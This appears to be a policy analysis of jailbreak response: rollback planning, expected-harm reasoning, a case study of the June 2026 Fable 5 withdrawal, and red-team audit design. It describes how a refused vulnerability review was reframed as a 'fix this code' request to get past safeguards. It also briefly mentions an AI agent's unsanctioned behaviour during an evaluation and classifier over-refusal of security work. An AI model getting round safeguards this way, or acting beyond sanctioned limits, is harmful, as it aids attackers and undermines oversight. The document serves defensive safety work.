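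To rehearse a rollback, staff should move some real traffic to the baseline and back, and measure the time from the first alarm to the final check. They could begin with the company's internal users to limit the disruption. At least one drill should take place at night without the usual incident commander, to test whether the deputies know which decisions they may make and have the access to carry them out. The developer should also include a reseller and a few pinned customers, since they too have to act during a rollback.

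As with a patch, the time target should depend on how soon a jailbreak could cause harm. To meet a target shorter than 12 hours, the developer may have to keep enough servers in reserve, with some already running the baseline.

The plan also needs enough people for a long incident. Microsoft warns that exhaustion impairs judgement and that reading harmful material for days adds to the strain. It recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers. With only one commander and one deputy, each would have to work 12 hours a day to provide round-the-clock cover.

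### What no rollback can reach

A rollback changes only the models that the developer and its partners run on their own servers. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it can't alter or delete private copies. Z.ai, for example, says it has rehearsed a worldwide rollback, but it can't apply one to downloaded GLM models.

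The same is true of copies that others have fine-tuned from downloaded weights. These may have new names and different safeguards, and the developer may not know they exist.

A rollback also cannot take back answers that users have already received. In O'Brien and colleagues' example of a pathogen design, closing the user's account may contain the incident if the developer acts early. Once the user has circulated the design, closing the account no longer contains the incident, but restricting the model can still prevent others from getting similar help. A rollback does not undo an agent's past actions, such as sending emails or changing a customer's code.

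The saved logs can help limit this remaining harm. If an attacker used the jailbreak to find flaws in a company's software, the developer can tell the company what the attacker learned so that it can fix the flaws. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak enables more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government could help protect the likely targets.

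## When a rollback lowers the risk

After a rollback, attackers lose the vulnerable model but can still use the older one. After a withdrawal, they can try the developer's other models or a competitor's. Neither response is certain to reduce harm, and a rollback can even increase it. The case for rolling back or withdrawing a model depends on five premises:

1. The jailbreak gives attackers real uplift.
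2. The earlier version resists the jailbreak, or lacks the capability that makes it dangerous.
3. Attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.
4. No patch will work soon enough.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the loss to users, including people who use the model to defend computer systems.

Even a developer that withdraws a model without replacing it usually needs the earlier version to be safer, because developers usually keep older models in service and attackers can switch to those on their own.

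### A worked example

A simple formula shows how a model's resistance and its capability combine:

Expected harm = attempts × success rate × uplift

The success rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Uplift here means the added chance that a successful attempt leads to serious harm. In this invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts. They succeed 30% of the time against the current model and 60% of the time against the older one, which has weaker safeguards. The older model is also less capable, so its uplift is only 0.1%.

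| | Current model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious jailbreak | 1,000 × 30% × 2% = 6 harmful results | 1,000 × 60% × 0.1% = 0.6 |
| Minor jailbreak | 1,000 × 30% × 0.1% = 0.3 | 1,000 × 60% × 0.1% = 0.6 |

When attackers break the older model twice as often as the newer one, a rollback reduces harm only if the older model gives them less than half the uplift. The rollback prevents nine-tenths of the harm if the jailbreak is serious, but doubles the harm if the jailbreak unlocks only what the older model could already do.

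A rollback can also lower the risk when both versions are equally capable. If a recent update introduced the weakness, the version before it might have a success rate of 3% with the same 2% uplift, which again gives 0.6.

The number of attempts stays the same in the example, but an easier target might attract more attackers. That would make the older model more dangerous than it appears in the table.

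### Whether the uplift is real

Many confirmed jailbreaks give attackers very little added capability. But reliably scoring capability gain on the CJS scale takes time, so the developer may have to decide whether to roll back before testers finish.

Suppose the developer can't yet tell whether the jailbreak is the serious one from the example or the minor one. If *p* is the probability that it is serious, the expected harm of leaving the current model in service is 6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). This exceeds the older model's 0.6 when *p* is above about 5%. So, leaving aside the loss to users, the developer doesn't need to be confident that the uplift is real before it rolls back. By the same reasoning, it should restore the current model once tests show that the jailbreak is minor.

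### Whether the older model is safer

Newer models often have much stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one. The UK government reports the same result in terms of time, saying that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) puts the times at about ten minutes and over seven hours.

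The first time was so short because the team used a public attack it already knew. This is probably a common problem with frozen baselines, since people have had longer to find and publish attacks on an older model.

The fortyfold difference comes from a comparison of only two models, so it may not apply to other older models. Davies also calls time a rough measure. He found large differences unrelated to age. Among the latest models, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, depending on the developer. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because its developer had concentrated on biology. A developer therefore needs to test its own baseline on the kind of misuse that the jailbreak allows.

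Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and additional training. Greater capability contributed little, and in a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. This helps the case for rollback, because a developer can put some of its newer classifiers in front of an older model. If those classifiers cut the success rate in the example from 60% to 30%, the older model's expected harm would fall to 0.3, and a rollback after a minor jailbreak would no longer make matters worse.

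Attack methods also improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated technique that, according to CNAS, became the strongest way to jailbreak closed models and made jailbreaks easier to find. A baseline that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 might take less time with current methods.

A rollback removes more capability in some subjects than in others. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months. On that trend, a model eight months older could complete tasks about half as long, which might rule out many serious attacks. In biology, by contrast, models had already outperformed PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended questions in early 2024. Moving users back one generation might give attackers a model with weaker safeguards and most of the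 knowledge they wanted.

### Whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere

Uplift already excludes help that other available tools provide. But graders may not count a competing model as available if an attacker would first have to jailbreak it.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. At the time, an attacker who lost access to a Mythos-class model might have gotten similar help from GPT-5.5.

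But most attackers are less skilled than the institute's testers, and a jailbreak that takes specialists six hours might be too hard for them. A withdrawal can also be useful without stopping everyone. If a third of the harm in the serious case moved to other companies' models, withdrawing this one would still prevent four of the six harmful results.

Any such benefit is probably temporary. The trends report puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. Withdrawing a model could give defenders a few months to fix their systems, but it is unlikely to deny attackers a capability permanently.

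### Whether a patch would come too late

A rollback may not be faster than a patch. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, while Sangfor can retrain its classifier in 16 hours. If a patch will be ready before the rollback reaches all users, rolling back disrupts everyone for little benefit.

A partial fix may also be good enough for a few days. Suppose the developer in the example makes its classifier much stricter within an hour, which cuts the success rate of the serious jailbreak from 30% to 3%. Expected harm falls from 6 to 0.6, the same as after a rollback. The stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests, but users keep the newer model.

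A developer that has just discovered an unexpected weakness should be cautious about its first estimate of how well a patch works. A patch that stops 99% of attempts with the original prompt may stop far fewer with a modified one. A frozen baseline at least already has test results, which is a reason to prefer rollback when a single successful attack could kill many people.

### What users and defenders lose

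Cybersecurity is unusual because taking a model away can directly cause the kind of harm the developer wants to prevent. Defenders use the same models as attackers to find flaws, which they can then fix before anyone exploits them.

In the same example, suppose security teams prevent eight successful attacks with the current model over the same period, and could prevent five with the older one. After a serious jailbreak, a rollback prevents 5.4 harmful results but lets through three attacks that defenders would have stopped, so total harmful results fall by 2.4. Withdrawing the model when defenders have no substitute prevents six harmful results but lets through eight attacks, so the total rises by two. Rollback is then better than withdrawal, even though it leaves attackers a model they can break.

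Nobody could estimate these quantities so precisely in a real incident. A developer can count the misuse it detects, but not the attacks that never happened because someone fixed a flaw in time. Other users' losses are also hard to compare with a small chance of disaster. A developer can still ask which users have a good substitute. Someone who uses the model to edit letters can probably manage with an older version for a week, while a security team halfway through checking a hospital's software may not be able to.

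Companies also have less reason to share a minor finding if they expect it to lead to a withdrawal. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the US government's action against Fable 5, Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government.

### Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June 2026

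Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Over the next two days, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to get cybersecurity help from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

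On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

Officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Herrera and Nolan report that the government gave Anthropic a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Anthropic asked for details because the Commerce Department's own testing of Fable 5 had found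 no significant concerns.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the export control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both offline for everyone. Its other models stayed in service.

### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the post, the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Business Recorder quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei "refused" and that officials then issued the export control "reluctantly".

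Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He thought this was inconsistent for a company that presented itself as safety-first and, by his account, had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. He denied any connection with the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

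Other officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. One told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability Mythos had reached. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, some officials also blamed Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a body to review new models, though the review was supposed to be voluntary.

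The administration may also have acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source for this. Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion is unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised it with the company.

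A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed that he had refused and told the New York Times that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can offer to discuss a problem while declining to take its product down within 90 minutes.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the evening of the shutdown, describes the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence and the directive didn't explain the security concern.

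Anthropic argued that it had never promised perfect safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic believed that with its layered safeguards, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on the market.

Anthropic therefore objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding. It said that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

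The claim about new releases is right if models must have no jailbreaks, because the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But the official who spoke to Axios described a narrower standard, which would apply only to models at or above the level of Mythos. Under that standard, developers could still release most new models but would have great difficulty releasing their most capable ones.

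Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers it had produced, while the administration was more concerned with what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic's approach is better for deciding how much harm a known technique can cause. The administration's concern is reasonable while nobody knows which other requests the technique works on, since a few harmless examples can't show that the technique would fail on a dangerous request.

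### Katie Moussouris's review

Before the directive, Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She had helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, had created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

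Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* sets out her findings. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted some. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

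Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass of the safeguards. Security teams constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she thought helping with this was the most valuable thing a model could do for them. She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out the difficulty with this position. The model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. A script that tests whether a fix works may also show how to exploit the unfixed version. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only that the model found vulnerabilities.

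Under the definition used to confirm a jailbreak, Moussouris was probably too quick to say there wasn't one. Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request in one form and allowed much the same request in another. It is less clear whether the answer broke a stated policy, since Anthropic placed it within the safety margin. Her stronger point is that the answers were ordinary defensive work, which matters in judging how serious the jailbreak was.

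She was also only partly right about a fix, because Anthropic's retrained classifier did block the technique, though it hindered ordinary coding work much as she had predicted.

Her review is valuable because, as far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. But Anthropic chose her to read it, and her post reviews the paper and doesn't report any tests of her own.

### Applying the argument to Fable 5

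Anthropic also ran the comparison with weaker models itself. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the smaller and older Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, the technique gave attackers no uplift in the cases that Amazon tested.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several officials considered Amazon's document misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter against the export controls, though Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the paper. None of this shows how the technique would have performed on harder tasks. Moussouris describes a process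 with several manual steps, whereas Mythos was notable for combining vulnerabilities into a complete attack by itself. Kahn therefore concludes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, didn't unlock Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

For the same reason, the older model was not much safer. Opus 4.8 remained available after the shutdown, and according to Anthropic it could find the flaws without a jailbreak, so an attacker who had used Fable 5 to find them on Friday afternoon could have continued with Opus 4.8 that night. This looks like the minor jailbreak in the worked example, with an older model that gives the same help more readily. If Amazon's technique had given access to everything Mythos could do, Opus 4.8 would have been a much safer replacement.

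Attackers could also have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, since the directive covered only Anthropic's models. The administration answered that no other model matched Mythos, and by June it had some support for this. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, while GPT-5.5 had failed one of them in April. This difference matters only if the jailbreak gave access to those abilities, which nobody had shown publicly.

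No developer could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic could perhaps have made its existing classifier stricter, but the successful request looked like ordinary programming, so to be sure of blocking it, Anthropic might have had to send almost all coding work to Opus 4.8. Even this would have left Fable 5 available for other work. The 90-minute deadline made sense only if officials believed that serious harm could follow within hours, and they have not published evidence for that.

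The loss to users was large. Companies, researchers and hospitals in Britain lost access, according to a British MP whom Nolan cites. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's vetted partners. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was little reason to do this, because Mythos 5 didn't depend on Fable 5's safeguards. But the government had other worries about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China, to a list of 111 that officials had approved.

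The open letter's claim that the withdrawal took the best tools away from defenders is in tension with its claim that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. If attackers can easily switch to GPT-5.5, defenders can too. The signatories could reply that Mythos-class models are better overall, and that the jailbreak unlocked only routine work that other models do equally well. In that case, losing Mythos 5 would be serious for its users. Losing Fable 5 probably mattered less to security teams, because its safeguards already blocked so much of their work.

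The best defence of the shutdown is that officials had to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. A major technology company had warned them about a model released three days earlier, and they may have suspected that a hostile group was already involved. In the worked example, a 5% chance of a serious jailbreak is enough to justify a rollback if the loss to users is ignored. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak and that the dispute was absurd, but he still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He argued that a government that claims an emergency deserves some deference at first, and that people should then examine its evidence.

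That argument supports a short suspension while testers from Anthropic, Amazon and the government try the technique on harder targets. It weakens with each day of testing that finds nothing worse. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks, and the public evidence doesn't show that the jailbreak justified a suspension that long.

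## What a red-team audit covers before redeployment

Before a withdrawn or rolled-back model returns to users, its developer has to find out whether the repaired safeguards withstand deliberate attack. In a red-team audit, skilled testers try to break the safeguards within a stated scope and amount of effort, then report the results in writing. They attack the configuration that users will get and change their methods as they learn what it blocks.

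### Checks that are not audits

The quickest check after a fix is to run the reported prompt again. If the prompt no longer works, the fix has had some effect, but a reworded version may still work.

In a benchmark run, testers put a fixed set of attacks to the model and count how many succeed. This is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions, but a fixed set can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose team at Anthropic built and tested its newer jailbreak classifiers, warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a developer relying only on such tests can end up with safeguards fitted to the test cases. They recommend regular human red-teaming as well. A benchmark may also leave out part of the product. OpenAI runs its jailbreak benchmark without the full production safeguards and calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

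A bug bounty can draw on far more people than a developer could hire. But participants choose what to attack and when to give up, and they usually report only their successes. If a month passes without a report, the developer can't tell whether a hundred people tried and failed or nobody tried. A bounty is close to an audit if the developer sets the targets and records every attempt, as Anthropic did for its January 2026 test.

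### The reported jailbreak and its variants

Testers should first run the reported jailbreak many times on both the old configuration and the repaired one. If the jailbreak fails on both, the test is probably faulty, and the result shows nothing about the fix. Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June 2026 fix.

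Testers then vary the technique, for example by changing the wording, language, subject or length of the conversation. Someone outside the team that wrote the fix should create these variants, because that team probably trained the classifier on its own variants and would tend to think of similar ones again.

The audit should also run the same attacks on the developer's other models. CNAS wants the US government to test each reported jailbreak on models across the industry. A single developer can at least test the other models in the same family and the fallback model. For example, Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, lacks the classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activity, so a fix that works on Sol could fail on Luna.

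### Universal attacks

A fix blocks one technique, and a persistent attacker will look for another. The audit therefore needs an open-ended search for universal jailbreaks.

The testers' target tasks should come from the harms the developer most wants to prevent. In its threat model for cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes three: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. An audit that samples forbidden requests at random might spend most of its time on much smaller harms.

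The audit plan also has to define in advance what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for an automated grader. For each question, the grader has a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and it checks whether the jailbroken answer covers enough of them. It also checks whether the answer uses technical terms in the right context and gives concrete steps. A grader like this can grade thousands of answers consistently. But an answer could cover every topic and still contain an error that ruins the procedure, so experts should check at least the answers that pass.

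Some attacks also make the model less capable, but a developer can't count on this. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

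### Long conversations and agent tasks

The audit has to test whether an attack keeps working over a long task, because a technique that gets one forbidden answer may fail when the safeguards have many more chances to catch it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on several separate examples. It then ran the successful ones on longer evaluations such as CyberGym, in which the model works on hacking tasks through hundreds of tool calls. Running the short test first saves effort by eliminating most weak attacks. But it may also eliminate an attack that works only over a long conversation, so some testers should start with long tasks.

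A jailbroken agent with hacking skills is dangerous to test. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, and in October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A developer that has just withdrawn a model over its hacking abilities should isolate the test systems before anyone removes the model's safeguards.

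### Side effects of the fix

A change aimed at one kind of misuse can alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, particularly if the developer retrains the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on an August update to the models, shows how uneven the effects can be. The update was not a response to a jailbreak, and OpenAI changed the models but kept the same safeguards. The share of Sol's responses that complied with OpenAI's cybersecurity policy rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on prompts from real traffic but fell from 99.8% to 98.2% on synthetic ones. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such decline in its trials with real users, so the simulation may exaggerate the problem. Few people would think to check self-harm after changing a hacking safeguard,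 so an audit should include at least a short test in every area of harm that the developer's policies cover.

The fix may also reopen old jailbreaks, so testers should keep an archive of past ones and rerun all of them, with some variation. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, its outside testers helped confirm that later configurations were more robust against the jailbreak strategies they had already seen. The return of a known attack is one of the easiest failures to prevent, though an archive has the same limits as any benchmark.

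An audit needs to test harmless requests separately, because a developer can stop nearly any jailbreak by refusing nearly everything. The best evidence comes from real traffic. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran its new classifiers as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real requests without acting on the results. The classifiers would have refused 0.05% of those requests.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, 10,000 of them from security researchers. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals, and if all of them fell on the researchers, half their requests would be refused. Testers should therefore ask people in the affected professions to try their normal work with the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI consulted a council of security advisers. They wanted much authorised vulnerability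 research to remain available, as long as it used the researchers' own systems, open-source code or lab environments and produced only defensive results.

OpenAI's July report included a score for harmless biology questions alongside the scores for dangerous ones. The matching table in its August report covers only severe and dual-use prompts. Sol's scores improved on both types of prompt, but the table doesn't show whether the model also started refusing more harmless questions.

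### Monitoring and bans

Some attacks will succeed, so the audit should also examine what happens next. One approach is to have a few testers use a working jailbreak from ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who review suspicious activity. The testers can record how long it takes before someone notices, how many harmful answers they get in that time, and whether they can open another account afterward. This probably has to be a separate exercise, because testers searching for new attacks need accounts that the developer won't ban.

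The test should also measure whether different checks fail on the same conversations. On OpenAI's difficult test set, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 74.9% of the cybersecurity cases at the prompt and 79.8% at the answer. If those failures were independent, one check or the other would have caught about 95% of cases, but the overall figure was 80.6%. Assuming that figure includes cases caught at either point, checking the prompt added only 0.8 percentage points to checking the answer. In biology, the two checks caught 87.7% and 89.7%, and 94.8% overall, so on the same assumption checking the prompt added 5.1 points.

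### Anthropic's classifier test of January 2026

Anthropic's test, which covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is an example of a well-defined search for universal jailbreaks. It tested a system that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector that used very little compute monitored the model's internal activity during every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then used both scores together to determine whether to block the exchange.

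Participants in a bounty programme had to find one technique that would get the model to answer eight target questions. Anthropic gave them practice questions with the grading criteria and offered up to $35,000. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

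In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack passed on all eight questions. Anthropic ran similar tests on three earlier systems:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
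| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the final result was "zero universal jailbreaks", as CNAS summarised it, depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a subject. The high-risk vulnerability was universal by that definition, because it succeeded on six or seven of the eight questions. A stricter standard of all eight questions is also reasonable, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell which standard applied.

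No bounty participant passed on all eight questions against the two-classifier system either, yet experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same bounty result for the final system therefore doesn't show that it has no universal jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert attempt on it. It is also unclear how much better the final system was, because Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and the previous system's rate would have produced only one or two.

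The comparison in the table is also inexact because the systems protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The test ended before AISI developed its automated attack technique in February 2026, so it measured resistance only to earlier methods.

Even so, the results are good evidence that the final system was hard for motivated outsiders without special access to break. They would not be enough to justify redeploying a model after a hacking jailbreak, because the test did not cover hacking or agent tasks.

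### A fix for GPT-5.5 that AISI could not check

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 had a much smaller budget and went much worse for the developer. AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours, and a configuration problem then prevented it from checking the final repair. This comes from OpenAI's own account, which doesn't specify the problem.

Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious one they had verified. That claim covers only those testers' campaigns. The public record therefore contains a broad jailbreak and a repair, but no independent evidence that the repair stops that jailbreak.

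Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the system doesn't call it properly. The faulty setup in AISI's copy could have created a new vulnerability if it had been in the public version. Before an audit starts, testers should confirm that their copy behaves like the version due for release. They could run a few dozen prompts with known outcomes on both and compare the classifiers' decisions, then repeat the check on the live service after redeployment.

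### The search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more heavily. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then blocked the strongest attack it found, but an attacker who knew about the new safeguards would presumably try to design another.

Four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month from 3 June 2026. They combined human experts with automated methods and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before the July launch, but doesn't say how many there were.

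AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and they often took only hours to develop. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI could then attack the changed system in the next round. AISI had not managed to do this for the final version of GPT-5.5. It still expected to find similar jailbreaks after the last round, so the repeated rounds are evidence that OpenAI could mitigate individual jailbreaks, but not that few were left.

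It isn't obvious why AISI kept succeeding after so much automated searching. Its experts may have been better at finding jailbreaks. They also knew much more about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would, but the private organisations had similar access.

### How much access testers should have

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the private testers a connection that behaved like the public product but also showed the monitor's written reasoning and each classifier's decision in real time. AISI had the same kind of information, plus the exact wording of the policy. Security specialists call this grey-box access because the testers can see part of how the system works.

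Grey-box access partly makes up for testers' limited time. They have weeks, while attackers have as long as the model is in service and can share what they learn. The access also shows the developer why an attack worked. One objection is that it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, since no criminal can read the monitor's reasoning. A sensible audit would use testers with and without this access and report their results separately, because breaking the safeguards in six hours with inside information is a different finding from doing so in six hours with an ordinary account.

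### Hours and skill

Total testing hours are hard to interpret without knowing the testers' skill. Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing produced one high-risk vulnerability, whereas AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. The safeguards and subjects were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but even a thousand hours of trying familiar tricks can't replace a few hours of work by a tester who invents new ones.

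Red-teaming hours are also hard to measure. Anthropic estimated the total from its server logs, in five-minute blocks, and relied on participants' own reports of how long each successful attack took. When counting attempts, it left out participants whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they may have been using the free access for something else. Including ordinary use would have made the system look more heavily tested than it was.

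Each of the main testers in the audit should have considerably more time than the original finder took to discover the jailbreak. If an outsider needed 40 hours to find the technique, testers of similar skill would have had a poor chance of finding even that one in 20 hours.

### People and automated search

Automated search is good at trying huge numbers of small variations, and a developer can rerun it overnight after every change. People are better at noticing that a safeguard rests on a mistaken assumption and at inventing new kinds of attack. The two also work well together, as when experts used automated tools to break Anthropic's two-classifier system.

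If time is short, it makes sense to use automated search mainly for variants of the reported jailbreak, where testers already know roughly what to look for, and to have experts work on new universal attacks and agent tasks. OpenAI continues its automated search on deployed models, and a developer could do the same after redeployment.

### Independence from the team that wrote the fix

The people who wrote a fix had particular attacks in mind, and their tests will probably reflect the same assumptions. They also want the model back in service. They should explain the system to the testers and reproduce what the testers find, but other people should choose the attacks, grade the results and decide when testing ends.

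Hiring an outside company doesn't guarantee an independent audit. OpenAI prefers testers it has worked with over many launches, because they already know its policies and safeguards and can work more efficiently. But after several years, such testers may depend on the developer for income and fall into testing its models the same way each time. A developer could keep its regular testers and add one team that has never worked on its models.

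Even a government institute relies on the developer for the configuration it tests and, in the GPT-5.5 case, for the list of malicious requests. Testers could reduce this dependence by adding their own target tasks and hiding them from the team working on the fix until the audit is over. Otherwise, the developer might train its classifiers on requests very similar to those in the test.

### When to stop

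Before anyone sees a result, the audit plan should specify when testing will end. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to stop after the first week in which testers find no new problems.

A statistical stopping rule works well for some measurements. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps an evaluation running where results are still uncertain and stops it where estimates are precise or stable. It would suit measuring, for example, how often the old jailbreak still works or how often the new classifier blocks harmless code. It is less suitable for finding unknown attacks, because the success rate can look stable at zero until a tester has a new idea.

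For the search, the developer could require a set number of expert hours without a finding above a certain grade. Those hours should be spent on the final configuration, because earlier testing covers a different version. OpenAI's private testers worked on GPT-5.6 for over a month, but OpenAI was improving the safeguards throughout, so the released version was tested for less time than that. A strict rule would restart the count after every change. That could keep a model offline indefinitely if each round finds something small, so the developer might restart the count only after changes to the safeguards under test, and rerun the archive of old jailbreaks after other changes. The number of hours needed depends on what the results can prove statistically.

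### What the report should contain

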